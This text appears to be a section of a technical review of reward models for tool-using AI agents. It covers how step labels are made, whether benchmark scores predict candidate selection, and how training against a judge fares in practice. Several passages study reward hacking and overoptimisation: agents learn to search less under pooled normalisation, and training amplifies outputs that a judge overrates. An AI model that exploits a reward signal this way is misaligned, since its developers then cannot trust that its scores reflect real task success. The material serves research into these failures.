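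The remaining responses form the pairs. If five responses to one task score 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, they give nine pairs with different scores. In three of those, the preferred answer is also wrong. Both answers in every pair come from the same pool of five models, so the judge can't identify the preferred answer by distinguishing the dataset's text from a model's, as it could with injected mistakes or IBM's pairs. It could still learn to recognise the strongest of the five models, whose answers are presumably preferred more often.

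### Labels from a stronger model

Ma and colleagues have a stronger model label the steps of TRM's training trajectories, so they need no reference for each step. They took 15,000 questions each from HotpotQA and NQ and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them with a search tool. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 each finished trajectory and asked it two yes-or-no questions about every search:

- Was the search necessary, in the sense that it helped to make progress on the task?
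- Was it a good query, meaning clear, precise and relevant?

A search is labelled good (1) only if both answers are yes. Even a minor flaw in the query makes the label 0. For example, one agent had to find the nationality of Bill Dvorak's fifth cousin but searched for Bill Dvorak's own nationality. DeepSeek-R1 marked the query as low-quality. Another agent had to say whether two airports are in the same country and searched twice for whether Puerto Rico and the United States are in the same country. DeepSeek-R1 marked this as unnecessary.

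Some labels depend on preferences as much as on correctness. In trajectories where the agent writes code to solve maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 marked one program as unnecessary because it only multiplied four numbers, which is easy to do by hand. It marked another as low-quality because it contained unused code, although the output was right. A developer who cares more about reliability than tidiness might want the opposite labels, and would have to change the labelling model's instructions to get them.

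Both questions seem to matter. Ma and colleagues trained small search agents with reinforcement learning, using different versions of the labels. The agents' average accuracy was 31.1% with the quality question alone, 32.3% with the necessity question alone and 34.9% with both. An agent trained without step rewards scored 32.8%, so neither question alone improved accuracy. With the quality question alone, the agent made almost four searches per question instead of fewer than three, presumably because nothing discouraged well-phrased but pointless searches.

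Ma and colleagues also compared TRM with AgentPRM, a method that labels a call by whether it can lead to a correct answer. This labelling requires a known final answer but no judgement from a stronger model. The agent trained with AgentPRM scored 31.9%, three percentage points below the one trained with TRM. A call can lead to a correct answer and still be wasteful, which may explain part of the difference.

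Ma and colleagues had human annotators check the labels on 100 trajectories. The annotators judged 89% of DeepSeek-R1's answers correct on each of the two questions. A panel of three models gave lower figures, 86% for necessity and 75% for quality, even though it included DeepSeek-R1. If the mistakes on the two questions are independent, both answers are right for about 79% of the calls (0.89 × 0.89).

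Random mistakes in the labels do less harm than one might expect when the judge compares single calls. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random and a call has probability $p$ of being good. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly gives that call the score

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.11$, the scores range from 0.11 to 0.89 instead of from 0 to 1, but better calls still get higher scores. This becomes a problem when TRM multiplies the scores in a trajectory, because two faultless calls then give 0.89², or 0.79, and four give 0.63. Label noise therefore adds to the product rule's penalty on long trajectories.

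Systematic labelling mistakes are worse than random ones, because more data doesn't average them out. DeepSeek-R1 labelled its own searches, so whatever led it to make a bad search may also have led it to label that search as good. It also labelled each search with access to the rest of the trajectory, including what the search returned and what the agent did next. TRM has to score a search without access to what comes later, so some labels depend on information it doesn't have.

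### Which parts still need a reference

The four methods differ in where the actions come from and in how much a developer has to know in advance.

| Method | Better action | Worse action | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | The dataset's correct action | Written by a model told to make a mistake | A correct trajectory |
| Comparison with a reference | The dataset's correct call | A real mistake by one of 11 models | A correct call for each request |
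| Scoring by rule | The higher-scoring of two model responses | The lower-scoring one | A correct response for each step |
| Labels from a stronger model | None, as each call gets its own label | None | A strong enough model, and final answers |

TRM needs known final answers because it also learns to score the agent's answer. Ma and colleagues limit their study to tasks with checkable outcomes, such as factual questions and code. They leave open-ended tasks to later work, along with very long trajectories, for which they consider their step labels less reliable.

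Software can generate references without a person writing them. An automated pipeline produced APIGen, and its multi-turn successor, APIGen-MT, simulates the conversations between agent and user. But someone or something still has to confirm that each reference does what the user asked. Li, Tu and colleagues check that a call is well formed and that it runs without an error. A reference that creates a folder called "tmp" when the user asked for "temp" would pass both checks.

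People can focus on reviewing the cases where automatic checks disagree. Li, Yao and colleagues had three language models check the ToolPRMBench pairs, then kept a pair if all three approved it and dropped it if all three rejected it. People reviewed only a subset of the pairs on which the models were split. This saves much work, but a mistake that all three models share enters the data unreviewed. If people checked a small random sample of the unanimous cases, they could estimate how often that happens. The human check of 100 verified pairs partly does this, but it doesn't separate unanimous cases from split ones.

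None of these four projects trained a second reward model on the same number of human step labels, so their results show that synthetic labels can work, but not how much accuracy a developer loses by using them.

### How many labels, and which ones

TRM improved quickly with the first labels and slowly after that. The table shows the accuracy of the trajectories that the 3B model selected from five candidates. "Share of the gain" is each improvement over no selection, divided by the improvement from 10,000 labelled trajectories.

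| Labelled trajectories | HotpotQA | Share of the gain | 2WikiMultiHopQA (held out) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 24.5% | | 11.7% | |
| 1,000 | 31.0% | 78% | 15.8% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 28.8% | 51% | 16.4% | 79% |
| 5,000 | 32.4% | 94% | 17.8% | 102% |
| 10,000 | 32.9% | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |

Training on 1,000 labelled trajectories, a tenth of the full set, gave roughly two thirds to three quarters of the benefit, and the second 5,000 added almost nothing on the held-out questions. *AgentProcessBench* also has 1,000 trajectories, so collecting a useful number of human labels is expensive but feasible. These results cover only one search tool and short trajectories. An agent with hundreds of tools would probably need more labels, because each tool fails in its own ways. Ma and colleagues used 20,000 labelled trajectories for the code tool but did not compare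 smaller sets.

The choice of training examples can matter more than their number. Li, Tu and colleagues' judge did best when trained on 30,000 selected pairs rather than 40,000. With 30,000 random pairs instead, its score was 4.6 points lower, a difference of 138 of the benchmark's 2,983 pairs. That difference is too large to attribute to the choice of test pairs, though chance variation in training could explain some of it.

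Their selection method explains why the largest set was not the best. It groups the candidate pairs by source dataset and by the difference between the two scores, in ten bands from (0, 0.1] to (0.9, 1], which gives up to 70 groups across the seven datasets. Within each group, it ranks the pairs from the most complex task to the least. It then takes every pair from the smallest groups and divides the remaining places as evenly as possible among the larger ones. When the target rises from 30,000 to 40,000, the small groups have already been used up, so the extra pairs come from lower in the large groups' rankings, where the tasks are simpler.

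A random sample, by contrast, reflects whatever the datasets contain. APIGen's single-turn requests make up half of the 119,000 segments, so they would probably dominate such a sample unless the later filters removed most of them. APIGen-MT contributes another 20,000 segments but covers only 26 tools, while BUTTON's 21,000 segments cover about 22,000 tools. Synthetic datasets of similar size can therefore expose a judge to very different numbers of unfamiliar schemas.

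## Does a good benchmark score hold when the reward model is put to use?

Developers usually test reward models on fixed sets of labelled answers because this is quick, but their goal is an agent that completes more tasks. Reward models that score well on a tool-use benchmark tend to be better at choosing among an agent's outputs, at least on tasks like those in the benchmark. Training an agent against a reward model is a harder test, because the agent changes in response to the scores. The few published results with tool-using agents show gains of about one to four points over training on outcomes alone. None of them clearly tests a trained reward model on tools that weren't in its training data.

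### Do benchmark scores predict better selection?

Agarwal and colleagues built FC-RewardBench so that developers could compare reward models without running a full selection test for each one. They tested it with eight general reward models and the three versions of ToolRM. Each reward model chose among 32 outputs per request from six agents on five benchmarks. For each agent and benchmark, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the reward models' FC-RewardBench scores and the accuracy of the outputs they chose. The average correlation was 0.84, and the averages for individual agents ranged from 0.62 to 0.94.

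A correlation of 0.84 means that the benchmark score accounts for about 71% of the variation in accuracy after selection, compared with only 38% at a correlation of 0.62. With only eleven models, a single correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.96.

The three ToolRM versions could produce part of the correlation by themselves, because they were trained on tool calls and the other eight models weren't. Suppose the benchmark gave no information about which model selects best within either group. The correlation would still be about 0.44 if the gap between the groups were twice the spread within each group on both measures, and about 0.83 if it were five times the spread. The general models' scores vary widely, so the gap is probably not that large and the benchmark probably does help to rank them. Calculating the correlation for those eight alone would show whether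 it does.

The gain can also be small even when the correlation is high. Selection with the 14B ToolRM added 25 points for the weakest agent and about two for a strong one, yet the correlation between reward models' benchmark scores and the agent's results could be equally high in both cases. This ToolRM also has the top score on FC-RewardBench, which contains only single-turn requests, but it lowered four agents' scores on multi-turn tasks.

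Li, Yao and colleagues ran a similar check on ToolPRMBench, using different models to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. They found a strong positive correlation between a model's ToolPRMBench accuracy and the gain from using it to select candidates. Models below 50% accuracy often made the agent's results worse.

Small differences in accuracy can matter a lot when a judge picks a winner by knockout. Suppose only one of eight candidates is right. If the judge prefers it with probability $q$ in each comparison, it wins all three rounds with probability $q^3$.

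| Accuracy in each comparison | Chance of selecting the right candidate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6.4% |
| 50% (guessing) | 12.5% |
| 60% | 21.6% |
| 75% | 42.2% |
| 90% | 72.9% |

Among real candidates, several may be right, or none, and a judge is likely to make similar mistakes on similar candidates.

### The same benchmarks on both sides

The ToolPRMBench pairs and the tasks in the selection test both come from GTA and BFCL. The correlation therefore shows that scores on the pairs track success on those two benchmarks, but not that they predict success on others. A judge trained on BFCL pairs, as the ToolPRM models were, has an advantage on both the ToolPRMBench pairs and the selection test.

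The overlap matters most for BFCL, where general models as strong as GPT-5 score below 50% on the pairs. If these models also choose badly among live BFCL candidates, the odd labels at least agree with BFCL's grading. But a convention in that grading, such as failing an agent that asks a question first, would affect both the labels and the selection results. Testing selection in an environment that supplied no pairs would avoid this problem.

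FC-RewardBench also takes its requests from BFCL. Agarwal and colleagues' main best-of-32 averages come from five other benchmarks, so the requests don't overlap if the correlation uses the same five. But the tasks are still similar. Most are short, and in both cases an output counts as correct only if it agrees with a reference call.

### Choosing training data

Agarwal and colleagues also used the 14B ToolRM to choose training examples for an agent. They collected 16,000 examples from four sources, including APIGen-MT and SealTools, none of which had supplied training data for the reward model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on the whole set, on a random half, and on the half that ToolRM scored highest.

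| Training examples | BFCL | ToolAlpaca | NexusRaven | API-Bank 1 | API-Bank 2 | SealTools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 38.0% | 64.8% | 67.9% | 66.2% | 37.6% | 54.0% |
| All 16,000 | 54.1% | 43.0% | 75.5% | 57.4% | 63.5% | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Random 8,000 | 55.2% | 44.0% | 74.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% | 73.2% | 58.4% |
| Best-scored 8,000 | 55.4% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 63.7% | 66.2% | 73.7% | 62.5% |

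Fine-tuning on the best-scored half of the examples took half as much training as using the full set and gave a higher average. However, the whole advantage comes from the two levels of API-Bank, where fine-tuning lowered the agent's average in every case and the filter mostly reduced that drop. On the other four benchmarks, the average is 61.3% with all the examples, 61.3% with the best-scored half and 61.7% with the random half.

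SealTools accounts for much of the improvement over the untuned agent, because it supplied training examples as well as test tasks. With SealTools left out of the average, the untuned agent scores 57.3%, the agent trained on the random half 55.5%, and the agent trained on the best-scored half 60.3%.

It isn't clear why ToolRM scored some examples higher than others. The reward model learned mainly to compare answers to the same request, but filtering uses its scores to compare examples from different tasks. The filtering may have removed faulty examples, but the model may also have given higher scores to easier tasks or to one of the four sources. A random half with the same mix of sources as the filtered data would be a better comparison, and several such halves would show how much the result depends on which examples are chosen.

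### Why training an agent is a harder test

When a reward model selects among candidates, its scores don't affect which candidates the agent writes. Reinforcement learning, however, makes the agent more likely to produce whatever scored well, including outputs that the reward model overrates.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one large reward model as the true standard, in place of human raters, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimisation the smaller model's score kept rising while the true score levelled off and then fell, which they called overoptimisation. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

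They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence $D$ between the optimised model and the original. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, the true score approximately followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model and on the method. The second term grows with $d$, so a reward model that helps under light optimisation can do harm under heavy optimisation.

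Best-of-n sampling shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.20 for eight candidates and 2.50 for 32. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A KL penalty can restrain it, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty didn't improve the true score at a given divergence.

A judge's rare mistake can affect its benchmark score and the agent's training differently. Suppose an agent adds a needless `cd` in one output out of 1,000, and the judge scores that output 1 and all others 0.5. On a benchmark of 1,000 of the agent's outputs, this mistake would lower the judge's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, an output's new probability is proportional to $p\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $p$ is its original probability and $r$ is its reward.

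| How the developer uses the judge | Final outputs with the needless `cd` |
|---|---|
| No selection or training | 0.1% |
| Best of 8 | 0.8% |
| Best of 32 | 3.2% |
| Training with $\beta = 0.1$ | 12.9% |
| Training with $\beta = 0.05$ | 95.7% |

The judge is the same in every row, and so is its benchmark score.

### How a reward for good searches led to fewer searches

Ma and colleagues found a related problem when they used TRM, their process reward model, to train search agents. The agent received a reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for each search, based on TRM's score. GRPO normalises these rewards, and the results depended on which ones it averaged together.

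The simplest method pools all the search rewards from a group of trajectories. Later searches often build on earlier mistakes, so they tend to score below the pooled average and receive negative rewards. An agent can avoid these by searching less.

In this example, four trajectories open with searches scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Three of them continue with a second search, scoring 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The table shows what happens to the best and worst search in each turn.

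| Search | TRM score | Normalised over the group | Normalised by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best opening search | 0.9 | +1.37 | +1.41 |
| Worst opening search | 0.7 | +0.17 | −1.41 |
| Best follow-up | 0.6 | −0.43 | +1.22 |
| Worst follow-up | 0.4 | −1.63 | −1.22 |

With pooling, even the best follow-up gets a negative reward, while the worst opening search gets a positive one. Ma and colleagues therefore compare each search only with searches in the same turn. If $r_{g,i}$ is the score of search $i$ in trajectory $g$, the normalised reward is

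$$\hat r_{g,i} = \frac{r_{g,i} - \text{mean}_i}{\text{std}_i},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover only search $i$ across the group. The normalised rewards in each turn then add up to zero, so searching again carries no penalty on average.

Normalising by turn raised the agent's accuracy from 41.18% to 42.47%. Across seven question-answering datasets, the agent made an average of 2.72 searches per question with normalisation by turn and 2.36 with pooling. Pooling reduced searches most on datasets whose questions usually need only one fact. The average fell from 2.59 to 1.99 on NQ, but only from 3.19 to 3.01 on Musique, where questions need several facts. The published search counts are labelled as results for PPO, a different training method, but this is probably a mistake because PPO has no groups to normalise over.

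Ma and colleagues call this reward hacking. But if later searches really are worse on average, even a perfectly accurate reward model would create the same incentive as TRM, so a higher benchmark score would not have prevented the behaviour.

### How much weight to give the reward model

The opposite incentive can arise in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method that uses a second model to estimate future reward instead of comparing a group of answers. With PPO, Ma and colleagues add each search score, multiplied by a weight, directly to the reward. If the agent makes the maximum of five searches and each scores 0.9, a weight of 0.3 adds 1.35 to the reward, more than the 1 given for a correct answer. A weight of 0.05 adds only 0.225.

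The table shows the average accuracy of the 3B agent on the seven datasets for different weights.

| Weight on search scores | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (final answer only) | 32.8% | 42.3% |
| 0.01 | 32.2% | 43.5% |
| 0.05 | 34.9% | 43.3% |
| 0.1 | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| 0.3 | 30.6% | not tested |

With TRM weighted at 0.3, the PPO agent did worse than one trained without TRM. This looks like overoptimisation, but confirming it would require showing that TRM's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. Ma and colleagues chose their weights, 0.05 for PPO and 0.01 for GRPO, using results on the same datasets on which they report gains, so those gains are probably a little too high.

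### Gains from training with TRM

Ma and colleagues trained agents of two sizes with and without TRM on each of two tasks, answering questions with a search tool and solving mathematics problems with Python. The table shows the gain from TRM over training on the final answer alone, in percentage points.

| Agent | Tool | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Search | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search | +2.0 | +1.7 |
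| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Python | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Python | +1.6 | +1.5 |

The gains are small but positive in all eight comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single gain. The Python results are less convincing when broken down by test set. Each average weights five test sets equally, and two of these are editions of the AIME competition with 30 problems each. AIME accounts for most or all of the 1.5B agent's gains. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, that agent scores 75.8% with or without TRM under both training methods.

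These gains are smaller than the 8.4 points that TRM added on HotpotQA by choosing among five trajectories, but the baselines differ. The selection test compares TRM with no selection. In training, the agent already learns from correct final answers, so TRM can add only what the agent doesn't learn from those answers.

Several other rewards did worse than using the final answer alone. All the agents below are 3B models trained with PPO.

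| Reward added during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (final answer only) | 32.8% |
| A reward model that scores whole trajectories | 29.9% |
| StepSearch, which rewards relevant and informative searches | 30.7% |
| AgentPRM | 31.9% |
| TRM's scores combined into one per trajectory | 33.6% |
| TRM's score for each search | 34.9% |

The model that scores whole trajectories raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points on the three datasets of mostly single-fact questions, but lowered it by 3 to 15 points on the four that require combining facts. Ma and colleagues attribute its poor average to noise in the scores. A developer who tested it only on single-fact questions would have wrongly concluded that it was worth using.

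### Does the agent transfer, or the reward model?

TRM's training questions came from HotpotQA and NQ. Averaged over the four search comparisons, training agents with TRM added 2.0 points on those two datasets and 1.7 on the other five, so most of the benefit carried over. But the agents' own training questions followed the earlier Search-R1 project, which also used HotpotQA and NQ. TRM therefore scored searches only for those two datasets during the agents' training, and the agents then did better on the other five.

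The same applies to the transfer from search to code. Ma and colleagues tested agents trained to search on mathematics problems, which they could use Python to solve. With GRPO, average accuracy was 35.2% without TRM and 39.8% with it. With PPO, it was 33.1% and 36.0%. The percentages fit test sets of 500, 675 and 40 problems, so the GRPO agent solved 54 more of the 1,215 problems with TRM than without it. The difference is a little over two standard errors if the two results are independent samples.

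The transfer is useful, since an agent that learns to search only when necessary may also write fewer pointless programs. But TRM did not score any programs in this experiment, and Ma and colleagues built a separate TRM for agents trained to use Python. Using the search TRM to train a Python agent would test whether the reward model itself generalises to Python.

The TRM experiments also included a wider range of tools, with tasks such as reserving library books, calculating salaries and changing flight bookings. On these tasks, TRM raised the agent's F1 score from 39.7% to 43.3%. The labelling prompt for them includes the tools' descriptions and argument schemas, which the search and Python prompts don't need. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to check a call against an unfamiliar schema, but the gain in F1 doesn't show whether it did.

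### Agents that operate graphical interfaces

Some agents read screenshots and click or type instead of sending structured tool calls. Their individual steps are especially hard to judge, because the purpose of a click may become clear only several steps later. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing each finished trajectory into groups of steps that share a subgoal.

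The judge is Qwen3.6-27B, a prompted general-purpose model. It scores each action from 0 to 1 according to whether the action succeeded and whether it helped with the subgoal. It then scores the action's whole group in the same way and multiplies the two scores. For example, if a successful and efficient click scores 0.8 but its group is redundant and scores 0.2, the click's final reward is only 0.16.

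On CUARewardBench, which has human labels for good and bad actions, this method judged 81.3% of the actions correctly. The same model scored 67.3% and 70.8% with the benchmark's two standard prompts. The method's results were weaker on CUAStepBench, which labels every step. It found 57% of the wrong steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. SeekJudge, an earlier method, found 31% of the wrong steps with the same model, and 44% of the steps it flagged were wrong. The new method had the higher F1 score, 39.9% against 36.3%.

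Shang and colleagues then used the rewards to train a 7B agent with GRPO on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop. Scripts check the final state of the computer, so a high score from the judge isn't enough to pass a task.

| Training | Mean success rate over three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| Outcome reward only | 30.4% |
| Outcome reward and SeekJudge | 31.4% |
| Outcome reward and the new method | 34.5% |

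They also report single-run results, including 40.6% for the new method. The single run beats the three-run mean in all 12 combinations of method and application, which suggests it was the best of the three, so the means are the fairer comparison.

The results imply that there were 140 tasks, so the gain of 4.1 points over the outcome reward is about six tasks per run. That is roughly 1.3 standard errors if all attempts are independent, although testing both rewards on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat stronger. The judge with the higher F1 score was also the better training reward, but two judges are too few to establish that F1 predicts how well a judge works as a reward. Shang and colleagues tested the separate parts of their method only on CUARewardBench, so it isn't clear which parts are needed to improve the agent.

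The experiment also provides little evidence about transfer to other software. The agent was trained and tested on the same three applications, Chrome and LibreOffice's presentation and spreadsheet programs. CUARewardBench also consists of OSWorld trajectories, so the reward benchmark and the training experiment again use the same environment.

Shang and colleagues normalise process rewards over every step in a group of trajectories, much like the pooling that made Ma and colleagues' agents search less. Pooling may do less harm here because each action's training signal includes only its own process reward. In Ma and colleagues' method, the signal for an early search also includes the rewards of later ones, so penalties can accumulate over a long trajectory. Step scores may also fall less during a desktop task. Counting the agent's steps before and after training would show whether it had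 learned to stop early.

### Training an agent with ToolRM

The reward models for general tool calls have had less testing of this kind. Li, Yao and colleagues focus on how well their ToolPRM judges can tell right actions from wrong ones, and leave the effect on agent training to later work. Li, Tu and colleagues report in the abstract of the published version of their ToolRM study that their model supports reinforcement learning of an agent, but they give no figure there for the gain.

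Compute could decide whether a developer uses the generative or the discriminative version of a reward model. Suppose an agent produces eight answers to each request and a generative judge compares every pair in both orders. The judge's outputs averaged 1,200 tokens in 2025, so the 56 comparisons would take about 67,000 tokens per request. A discriminative model needs only eight scores. Its scores may not be comparable between requests, which is a problem for filtering data but not for GRPO, which compares only answers to the same request.
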